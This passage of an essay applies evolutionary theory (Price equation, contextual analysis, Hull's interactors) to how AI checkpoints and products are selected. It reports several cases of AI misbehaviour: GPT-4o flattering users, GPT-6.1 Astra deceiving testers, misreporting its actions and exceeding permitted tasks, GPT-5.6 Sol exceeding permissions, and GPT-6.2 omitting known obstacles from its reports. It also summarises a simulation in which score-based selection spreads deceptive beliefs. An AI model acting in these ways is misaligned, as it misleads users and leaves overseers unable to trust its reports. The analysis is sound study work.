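Within A, the average of *w* times *z* is 1.5 and the product of the averages is 1.125, a difference of 0.375. Within B, the figures are 0.5 and 0.125, so the difference is also 0.375. So in case 1 the Price terms are 0.125 between companies and 0.375 within them.

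In case 2 the company averages are the same as before, so the term between companies is again 0.125. The term within companies is zero, because all the checkpoints in a company do equally well.

The between-company term is thus 0.125 in both cases, though in case 1 it made no difference to any checkpoint which company owned it. Okasha illustrates the problem with an example from Sober (1984). Suppose tall organisms are fitter than short ones, whatever group they live in. A group with many tall members will then be fitter than a group with few, but most people would not call this group selection, because one can predict everything that happens without mentioning groups. Similarly, a company can look like the winner just because it owns several checkpoints that would have succeeded under any owner.

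### Contextual analysis

In 1987 the biologists Heisler and Damuth proposed a remedy from the social sciences, called contextual analysis. It treats the average of a group as a further feature of each member, so that a checkpoint has its own trait and also the feature of belonging to a company where the trait is common or rare. One then looks for the straight-line formula that best predicts fitness from both. Apart from a constant, it is

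*w* = β₁*z* + β₂*Z* + *e*,

where *e* is the error that remains. The coefficient β₁ measures how much fitness differs between checkpoints that differ in the trait but belong to companies with the same average. The coefficient β₂ measures how much fitness differs between checkpoints that are alike in the trait but belong to companies with different averages. Heisler and Damuth's condition for group selection is that β₂ is not zero.

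When the groups are equal in size, both coefficients can be calculated from the Price terms. β₁ is the term within companies divided by the variance of the trait within companies, here 0.1875. β₂ is the term between companies divided by the variance of the company averages, here 0.0625, minus β₁. In case 1 both divisions give 2, so β₂ is 0. In case 2 the first gives 0 and the second gives 2, so β₂ is 2. Contextual analysis therefore distinguishes the two cases, although they have the same company totals and the same Price term between companies.

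### Companies that always continue

In case 3, each company has the means to build exactly four successors, and it divides them equally among its checkpoints with the trait. A has three of these checkpoints, which leave 4/3 successors each, and B has one, which leaves four. The remaining checkpoints leave none.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors per checkpoint at A, with / without the trait | 2 / 0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 4/3 / 0 |
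| Successors per checkpoint at B, with / without the trait | 2 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 4 / 0 |
| Average fitness at A and B | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Price term between companies | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Price term within companies | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Checkpoint coefficient, β₁ | 2 | 0 | 8/3 |
| Company coefficient, β₂ | 0 | 2 | −8/3 |

The Price term between companies is now zero because the companies do equally well, but the company coefficient is −8/3, the largest in the table in absolute value. It is negative because a checkpoint with the trait does better where it has fewer rivals for the same four places. The coefficient reflects only an average effect. A checkpoint with the trait loses 8/3 successors by moving from B to A and the others lose none, while the fitted line gives a loss of 4/3 for both.

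Averages across companies would make cases 1 and 3 look like the same process. In both, checkpoints with the trait leave two successors on average, and checkpoints without it leave none.

Biologists call a process like case 3 soft selection. Okasha works through an example with fifty organisms in five groups of ten. Every group leaves twenty offspring, but within each group the large organisms leave more than the small ones, and the share of small organisms falls from 50% to 29%. The Price equation attributes the whole change of −0.21 to selection within groups. Contextual analysis divides it into −0.35 from individual selection and +0.14 from group selection, because any organism benefits from having small neighbours.

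Okasha thinks there is a case for either answer. Lewontin held that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level, and here the groups do not differ. But if a group's success can be a mere side effect of its members' traits, it seems right to control for those traits, as contextual analysis does. On balance Okasha prefers contextual analysis, while Sober and Wilson told him that there is no group selection in such a case. Sober and Wilson also define a group more narrowly, as the organisms whose traits affect one another's fitness. By that definition, a company's four checkpoints are not a group in case 1, so the misleading term between companies disappears. In case 3 they are a group, and the disagreement remains.

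According to Okasha, the puzzle arises because "group fitness" can mean either the average number of offspring that a group's members leave or the number of new groups that the group leaves. Lewontin's principle certainly holds for new groups, but it is open to dispute for the members' average. The example uses the members' average, since A and B produce models, not companies. Okasha says that neither method applies to counts of new groups. Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, argues that the Price approach suits counts of new groups and not the members' average, almost the reverse of Okasha's view. He defends contextual analysis against the problem cases that Okasha later raised, but concludes that for some of them there is no determinate answer to how much of the change was due to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no mathematical test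 for interactors has won general acceptance.

The Price result seems the better guide to Hull's question in case 3. Neither company did better than the other, so the companies' interactions with their environment did not make one line multiply at another's expense. A company's limit of four successors is part of the environment in which its checkpoints compete, much as the size of a nest is for chicks. A nonzero company coefficient therefore shows that the company matters, but not that it is the interactor. The case for the company as interactor is much stronger in case 2, where one company's checkpoints leave more successors than the other's and the checkpoints' own traits do not explain the difference.

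Even in case 2, the average of the trait may not have caused the success. With only two companies, any other difference between them would predict success just as well. Perhaps A had more money. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the terms of the equation have a causal meaning only if one already makes substantial assumptions about what causes what. In model succession, those assumptions would have to come from evidence about how staff made their decisions, including what they knew about the checkpoints they dropped.

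One can also apply the arithmetic to other pairs of levels, which philosophers call frameshifting. Sober and Wilson, for instance, treat the two copies of a gene in an organism as a group of two. By the Price equation, selection among genes then occurs only if one copy gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm. Okasha doubts that the same criterion must hold at every level. Still, frameshifting suggests that selection occurs among the models in a product only if the developer keeps some and replaces others, for example by keeping the search model but replacing the chat model.

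### A market with known roles

In most real cases one has to infer the interactor from the outcome. In the small market that Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built for *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the roles follow from the design. Twenty AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. The experimenters then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the same model rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent.

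In one of the two markets, a wrong answer cost 500 units and output length cost nothing, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a short piece of text) of output cost one unit, so an agent that wrote more than 100 tokens lost money. Nobody told the agents the rules or gave them feedback, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned how to succeed.

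Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version, without payments or bankruptcies, to reveal any bias in the rewriting itself. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. Prompts still varied and passed from agent to agent, but no prompt had an advantage. They ran each version ten times, and the table gives the averages for the first and last rounds.

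| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral version | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy and length rose in the neutral version too. With ten runs the rises were not statistically significant, but rewriting may have tended to make the prompts more elaborate. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared each market's last round with the neutral version's. Three of the four differences were significant. The fourth, the rise in tokens in the market that fined wrong answers, was not, and they do not attribute it to selection. Without the neutral version, the market would have seemed to cause the whole rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%.

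The agent is the interactor here. It answered and paid as a unit, and its prompt left the market when it went bankrupt. The prompt is the replicator, though only in a loose sense. The rewriting model's instructions let it add or remove sentences and change the framing, so a prompt did not always pass on its structure largely intact. Godfrey-Smith's requirement that offspring resemble their parents to some degree fits better. All the agents had the same weights, so the weights cannot explain why some agents outlasted others.

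A larger unit can still look like the interactor when selection acts on smaller ones. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. The leading family made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% in the neutral version. If families were treated as groups, the Price equation would probably give a sizeable between-group term, as it did for the companies in case 1. But the market charged each agent for its own tokens, regardless of its family.

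Pilgrim and colleagues describe selection as a process that works above the individual agent and acts on the composition of the population. This description doesn't separate the interactor from what Hull called the evolver. The population corresponds to the evolver because it is what changed, but agents went bankrupt one at a time. An agent's rivals affected how many copies its prompt left, because a prompt spread only when other agents failed and its own agent ranked among the top five. This is the same kind of dependence as in case 3, and it doesn't make the population the interactor.

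The most striking result is the collapse in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens, because that market did not penalise mistakes. Agents that wrote out their working were more often right, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82. When the market removed long-winded agents, it therefore removed most of the accurate ones too. So even when the interactor is certain, one can be wrong about which of its traits selection favoured. To find out, one can compare agents that wrote equally long answers and see whether the more accurate ones did better, as contextual analysis does with companies. In this market they could not have, since the rules charged only for length.

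The experiment used a single model and one simple task, and its agents did not trade or communicate, so it does not show how strong such effects are in real markets. Commercial models also have no equivalent of its neutral version. No developer has chosen at random which checkpoints to continue over several generations, which would show which changes come from training methods alone. If successive models grow more accurate or more talkative, training methods might have produced the trend whichever checkpoints the developers had kept.

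## How much is decided among checkpoints inside the laboratory?

Developers seldom publish records of the checkpoints they dropped. OpenAI came closest in the spring of 2025, after it withdrew an update to ChatGPT a few days after launch because the new model flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company builds and reviews such updates.

### From many training changes to one candidate

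OpenAI begins post-training with good answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for highly rated answers. The reward signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows OpenAI's written specification, and appeals to users. This resembles selection, but the variation is among answers, and the process changes a single set of weights.

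Staff produce different models by altering the training process. For each update, they test many small adjustments separately, then combine adjustments in one updated model. Only that model goes to review.

| Step | Candidates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of single training changes | "Many", with no figure given | Separate tests, which OpenAI does not describe |
| Offline evaluations | One | Scores in mathematics, coding and chat, and measures of personality |
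| Expert testing | One | Impressions of experienced model designers who talk with the model at length |
| Safety evaluations | One | Answers to malicious requests and to questions on subjects such as suicide |
| A/B test | One, against the model in service | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users |

At the time, a poor result in the safety evaluations could block a launch, while the other steps informed a judgement. OpenAI doesn't say who made that judgement, beyond "we", or how many users took part in the A/B tests.

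By the time of the review, the choice was between the new model and the one already in service. Most of the options had been eliminated earlier, in trials of training changes, the stage OpenAI describes least. The training change is the replicator because it spreads from those trials. Testing the trial model reveals whether the change works, so that model is the interactor even if nobody trains it further.

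Other developers may keep several candidates for longer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that a developer typically finishes with several variants of a new model, similar in overall quality but better at different tasks. The final choice is a compromise, and a clear lead on a public leaderboard can decide it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it. The next update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

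The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it. The staff had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back a model with good results, and they launched it because of the positive signals from users. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about software and AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model.

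OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that the model was endorsing users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI withdrew the model because of its agreeableness, which had probably helped it in a short trial.

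The case is good evidence about units because ChatGPT kept its name and interface while OpenAI replaced one checkpoint with another and then restored the first, so the difference in outcome came from the checkpoints. OpenAI first tried to keep the new checkpoint by adjusting the product around it with a new system prompt. When it gave that up, it withdrew the whole model, losing the fresher data along with the flattery, which is the "unitary effect" that Hull required.

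The sycophancy case also counts against treating the single training change as the interactor at this stage. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Someone who knew the result of every separate trial would have predicted the wrong outcome, much as a gene's average effect can be a poor guide to what it does in a particular body.

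Unlike in the case of the moths, OpenAI could bring the displaced version back, because it still had the weights. It has not said whether any later update was built from the withdrawn one. It added tests for sycophancy to its review and promised that deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch. Until then it had mostly used its tests for deception to track general progress. The way this version failed therefore changed the environment that later candidates faced.

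### Private variants on a public leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates skill from pairwise contests. On the scale they use, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

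of their contests. A lead of 100 points means 64%.

Singh and colleagues audited the site using data on two million contests among 243 models from 42 providers, held between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the operators let a few companies test several variants privately under false names and publish only the score of the one they preferred. By their count, Meta privately tested 27 variants between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images, while academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The researchers accept that private tests have legitimate uses, since a developer may want outside opinions of an unfinished model, but they object to the hidden scores and the unequal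 access. They propose a limit of, for example, three variants at a time, with every score made public.

To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere checkpoint. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both finalists on Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

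The gain from publishing only the best score grows with the number of variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain but report it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and these figures cannot both describe the same simulation. For a rough estimate, suppose a developer enters 27 identical checkpoints, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what the margins in the experiment imply. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so the developer could publish a score about 20 points too high without having improved anything.

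If the variants also differ in real quality, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, their scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The top scorer is about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead comes from real quality. A developer that continues the top scorer is therefore selecting partly on quality and partly on luck.

A variant that wins on the leaderboard may have no successors. Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one the public can use, and they cite Llama 4, where Meta released a different model from the one it had entered. The reputation that the ranked variant earned went to another checkpoint with the same family name. That variant was plausibly an interactor if the name is the replicator. If the weights are the replicator, we cannot tell from its high score whether it was one, because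 Meta has not published which of its variants it went on to train.

Variants that a company drops can still bring in data, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can collect every prompt that Chatbot Arena sends there. Singh and colleagues' share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Such data are useful for the same leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that resembles the arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. But users write their first prompt before they see any answer, so another variant in the same place would have collected much the same prompts. The variant's qualities hardly affected what the company gained, so this part of its contribution doesn't make it an interactor.

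### Do the candidates differ enough to matter?

Cohere's two finalists were 38 arena points apart, a lead that means winning about 55% of contests. If the margins of error are the usual 95% ones, the gap between two such scores has a margin of about 30 points, so the lead is only a little larger than chance could produce. A laboratory that picks one of several nearly equal finalists may be choosing by luck, which biologists call drift.

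The large gains between generations also seem to come from something other than choosing among checkpoints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model it released in September 2026, reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that surround it in use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and to large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Choosing among finalist checkpoints is unlikely to produce a difference that large. The difference depends more on plans that staff made before there was any checkpoint to test.

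But small differences can add up if successors inherit them. Suppose a developer picks the best of its variants in each of five generations and gains 14 real points each time. If every successor starts from the chosen weights and keeps the gain, the total is 70 points, or a 60% share of contests against the original. Training a new model from scratch interrupts this accumulation. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Any small advantages in its predecessors' weights were therefore lost, unless data or methods carried them over.

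An overall score can also hide the difference that matters, so similar scores don't show that the choice of checkpoint made no difference. The GPT-4o update looked at least as good as its predecessor on most of what OpenAI measured, but within three days OpenAI wanted to return to the predecessor. The objection therefore holds fairly well for general ability, where finalists tend to be close, but poorly for conduct.

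### When test scores choose the parents

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, examined what happens over many generations if test scores decide which models have successors. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers. One is its effect on the test score, and the other is its real value to the world. A belief that raises the score and has negative value counts as deceptive. The correlation between the two numbers, ρ, reflects how well the test tracks what people care about. If both numbers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

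1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

That is a quarter when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0), a tenth when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect.

Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and a parameter β sets how much more likely. The offspring copy their parent's beliefs, and in some versions of the simulation they swap a few beliefs at random. Eicher compares the copying to fine-tuning from a parent checkpoint and the swaps to changes in training data or feedback. In Hull's terms, the beliefs are the replicators and the whole model, which takes the test, is the interactor.

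With an uninformative test, the share of deceptive beliefs grew from a quarter to about 35%. With a perfect test, there were no deceptive beliefs at the start or the end. The strength of selection had little effect on the outcome and mainly changed how quickly the population settled. In another version, a tenth of the beliefs came from a cluster that scored as well as the benign beliefs but did harm, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. Selection may not explain the whole rise from a tenth, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also counted as deceptive at the start.

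Random swaps raised the average score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96. The average real value, already slightly negative, fell a little further with swaps as selection grew stronger. With new test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs alone, the average real value fell. A test that became more accurate over time reduced deception but also lowered scores. Only new questions, growing accuracy and random swaps together raised real value and cut deception without lowering scores.

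The simulation's beliefs are abstract, and their effects are independent and additive, so its percentages are not forecasts for real models. It also gives a whole population of models a chance to reproduce, while OpenAI's review compared one candidate with one incumbent. But its assumption about the gap between score and value is realistic. In the GPT-4o case, the tests did not measure flattery, and the A/B tests probably rewarded it. OpenAI's staff also had the testers' impressions, which the simulation leaves out, and decided against that evidence.

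### Failing to ship and failing to leave descendants

By September 2026 OpenAI's reviews covered much more of how a model behaves. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or fakes good behaviour, along with outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI had planned to release the next model in the line, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and misreported its own actions in some of them. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these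 respects. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the *Wall Street Journal* did not name them.

No customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so neither the market nor a product's reputation with users can have counted against it directly. The company doesn't explain the result. The next day, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on a cheaper model of the same generation. Two candidates from one company had different outcomes within two days, which is the kind of variation that screening off needs. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may accept different risks in a cheaper model.

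GPT-6.1 Astra never shipped, but its fitness may not be zero, because fitness here counts later models and an unreleased checkpoint can still have successors. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as a new version of Astra but does not say whether engineers started from the weights of 6.1. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which suggests that the later Astra models share its pretraining, though the summary doesn't name them.

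If engineers kept training GPT-6.1 Astra until it passed, its fitness is at least one when descent is counted by weights. If they instead went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained that differently, GPT-6.1 Astra's fitness by weights is zero, and the successor counts as the earlier checkpoint's descendant. Even then, GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed training data, or the staff may have learned from it which method to avoid. A checkpoint can also be released and leave no descendants, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update. Counting successors might therefore rank these two checkpoints in the opposite order from counting releases.

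GPT-6.2 Astra passed despite a fault close to one that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The quoted passages do not show whether the new models were better or worse than GPT-6.1 Astra in this respect. Jain had described safety decisions as a trade-off, and OpenAI evidently did not require a new model to match the last released one in everything.

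OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) less well than before, and it adjusted what they refuse to do. In cases like this, staff change the candidate during review and then pass it, whereas a moth cannot darken its wings after a bird has spotted it. So a model's success may depend partly on how easily staff can repair it, and some of the final checkpoint's traits may result from the test itself. Hull's definition allows for this, since it does not restrict where variation comes from, but a simple count of candidates kept and dropped understates how much staff decide during review.

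### Helping to build the next model

Checkpoints also do work in the laboratory. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning roughly that it could substantially speed up the company's research. The company uses the GPT-6.2 models internally, as thezvi notes. If a checkpoint helps write the code and run the experiments that produce its successor, one might count that help as an interaction that improves the checkpoint's chances of leaving descendants.

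Whether a checkpoint's help in the laboratory makes it an interactor depends on whether that help favours its own line over others. Suppose a developer has two checkpoints, D and E. D is the better programmer, and staff use it to speed up work on successors to both. D then raises the whole laboratory's output without giving its own line any advantage. If staff instead choose D as the starting point for the next model because it is so useful to them, its usefulness has caused its weights to be copied, and D is an interactor in the full sense.

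The rating is OpenAI's own assessment of what a model can do, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. It doesn't measure how much of the next model that model built or which line gained. A high rating could even work against a checkpoint by leading staff to keep it in the laboratory longer.

A checkpoint has a more definite route to influencing later models if it writes answers used in their post-training, even if nobody trains its own weights further. If staff choose D to write them because its answers are better than E's, the answers are the replicator and D is the interactor. OpenAI mentions the practice in its account of the GPT-4o updates, but doesn't say which models wrote the answers or how staff chose them.

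## Does a released product's success with users decide which line continues?

Unlike laboratory staff, users use a checkpoint only as part of a product. That product is the interactor only if it functions as a cohesive whole and its success or failure with users affects what the developer copies into later models.

### How well a product holds together

A product is most cohesive when a developer sells one model under one name, but many products are less cohesive. OpenAI updated "GPT-4o" repeatedly, and by April 2025 a loyal user had used at least six sets of weights under that name, so the user's loyalty is weak evidence about any one of them.

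A product may also contain a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each query. Suppose a router sends 90% of queries to a fast model, whose answers please users 80% of the time, and 10% to a slow model, whose answers please them 95% of the time. The product then pleases users 81.5% of the time. If the developer swaps the slow model for one that pleases users 20 points less often, the product's figure falls only to 79.5%, a change users would hardly notice. Because the developer can replace either model separately, the product's success or failure has little of the "unitary effect" that Hull required.

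Most public evidence about usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Its routing usually chooses among companies that host the same open-source model, based on price and speed. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found 14 open-source models that at least ten companies offered. Comparing hosts of the same model, they estimated that a 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% less usage, though OpenRouter's algorithm, rather than customers, may have chosen some of the hosts. A customer who moves to a cheaper host rejects one company's product but keeps using the same weights, so hosts can compete fiercely without affecting which line of models continues.

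Users also reach models through apps. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that two programming assistants, Cline and Roo Code, each used models from several companies. Both made substantial use of Optimus Alpha, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under a false name. So a checkpoint can gain users without its developer's name, though it probably helped that OpenAI offered this one free.

### Where a new model's users come from

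A popular launch can mean different things for a line. Suppose companies A and B each sell one model with 100 users. A releases a second model, which soon has 60 users. They may have switched from A's first model or from B's model, or they may never have used such a model before.

| Where the 60 users came from | A's first model | A's new model | B's model | A's share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
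| A's first model | 40 | 60 | 100 | 50% |
| B's model | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80% |
| New to the market | 100 | 60 | 100 | 62% |

The new model looks equally successful in every row. If its users came from A's first model, neither line has gained users from the other. If they came from B, A's line has gained users and B's has lost them, which may affect which line can afford to continue. If they are new users, A's share rises, but B keeps all its customers and can go on building models as before.

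Fradkin collected OpenRouter's public daily figures for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025 and examined three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek's model and Meta's Llama 3.1 did not obviously change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without a matching drop in use of any comparison model, including its own predecessor.

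Demirer and colleagues replaced Fradkin's paper with a larger study that runs to December 2025. They describe the move from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 as nearly one for one and found much the same when Claude 4 Sonnet appeared. These launches resemble the first row of the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model that xAI released in August 2025, resemble the last row. Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, partly because xAI had made arrangements with programming apps and at least one offered it free. Use of the leading rival models stayed on trend.

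Demirer and colleagues also write that xAI gained substantial market share from Google and Anthropic, which seems to contradict this. Both statements can be true because the market was growing so fast. Between January and April 2025, traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion, so a model whose use stayed flat would have lost about four-fifths of its share.

None of the launches clearly resembles the second row, where users desert a rival. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest, since it gained share as demand for DeepSeek's model and Claude 3.7 levelled off, but nothing changed abruptly on its release date. The method may partly explain this, since Demirer and colleagues plotted usage for 20 days on either side of each launch, which reveals sudden switching but would miss customers who left gradually over several months. The companies' shares of tokens did change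 a good deal over 2025. Anthropic's peaked at about half early in the year, Google's passed 40% by the middle of it, and xAI's rose after August. Lines therefore do gain and lose share against one another, even if few single launches show it.

OpenRouter isn't representative of the market, because its figures leave out ChatGPT and other companies' own apps, programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, and its customers tend to be young start-ups. But it also makes changing models easy, so one would expect more switching to rivals there than elsewhere, which makes the loyalty of Sonnet's users more striking. Claude 3.7 cost $3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and without extended reasoning it scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that people may have kept using it because it was better in ways that benchmarks miss,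 had a stronger brand, or worked better with particular programming tools. Usage figures can't separate these explanations, so they can't show whether its success was due to the checkpoint, the name or the product.

OpenRouter's study *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens. Its authors, who work for OpenRouter or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, conclude that no model dominates and that developers should combine several. That conclusion suits OpenRouter's business, since the company charges a fee for access to all of them. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, still gave more than 90% of their use to one. This evidence isn't neutral either, because Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models and two of the paper's authors work for Microsoft.

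Aubakirova and colleagues' data on how long users stay are more useful here. Most users of most models soon leave, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues think these customers had found the first model that could do a particular job and had built their systems around it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most heavily used models on the site but never acquired such a group, and Google still followed it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Loyalty to a product can even work against its line, because customers who have built systems around the old model are slow to adopt the new one.

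### How long a product leads

Users' choices can shape the next generation only if a product succeeds early enough for the developer to act on it. Demirer and colleagues tracked which model scored highest on an index that combines eight benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year. From about April 2024 the lead changed more often, usually through a small improvement. The most used model on OpenRouter typically kept that position for only a few months, and none of the ten most used models of December 2025 had existed in February. A later version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also reports frequent turnover among leading models and companies.

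Claude 4 Sonnet was on sale by May 2025, three months after Claude 3.7. Since pretraining alone takes weeks or months, Anthropic had probably done much of the work on Claude 4 before it could tell how well Claude 3.7 was selling. Sales of one model are therefore more likely to influence the model two releases later. By then the developer also has results from the model in between, which makes it harder for anyone to tell which model produced which results.

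A line can stay on top even when none of its products does for long. Among programmers on OpenRouter, the most used model was Claude 3.5, then 3.7, then 4, then 4.5, each taking over soon after its release, until Grok Code Fast 1 displaced Anthropic's line. Users may have chosen each version on its merits, or because Anthropic made it. Only the second would support treating a unit larger than the product as the interactor.

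### Who ends a product's run

Use of Claude 3.7 remained substantial after Claude 4 appeared, so the release of a better model does not by itself end the use of an older one. The developer ends it by withdrawing the older model. Demirer and colleagues had to assume that a launch did not coincide with a withdrawal that pushed users onto the new model, because users would then have switched whether or not they preferred it.

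When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in favour of a newer model, everyone who relied on GPT-5.5 there had to use something else, so the newer model's gain in users does not show that they preferred it. OpenAI may have withdrawn GPT-5.5 because demand was falling, because it had already scheduled the withdrawal, or because running both models was expensive. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many people had already switched while both models were available, and whether OpenAI would have kept GPT-5.5 if few had.

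Users have some power over when a model is retired. OpenAI, for example, returned GPT-4o to ChatGPT after users protested. But that decision kept an existing model on sale, and a model can stay on sale for years without having a successor. In Hull's terms, the protest affected the product's survival, which matters only if survival leads to more copying.

### Models whose descendants can be counted

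Developers of closed models seldom disclose which model they built from which. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can build on them, and many record the parent model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees for the site's 1.86 million models. The derivatives include fine-tunes, which have been trained further; quantizations, which store the same weights at lower precision so they run on smaller machines; adapters, which are small additions to a model; and merges, which combine several models.

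IBM's Granite 3.1 language model had 146 descendants over five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations, and only two of the fine-tunes had offspring of their own. The quantizations were all dead ends in Dawkins's sense, because people made them to run, not to train further. So even among published weights, some copies are used without leaving descendants, and the line continues through others.

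The most downloaded model also may not have the most descendants. On Hugging Face, the model with the most direct offspring was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, while the most downloaded was a model that detects explicit images. People can install a detector and use it unchanged, but they have reasons to modify an image generator, such as teaching it a new style. If fitness means number of successors, a ranking by downloads would therefore put the wrong model first.

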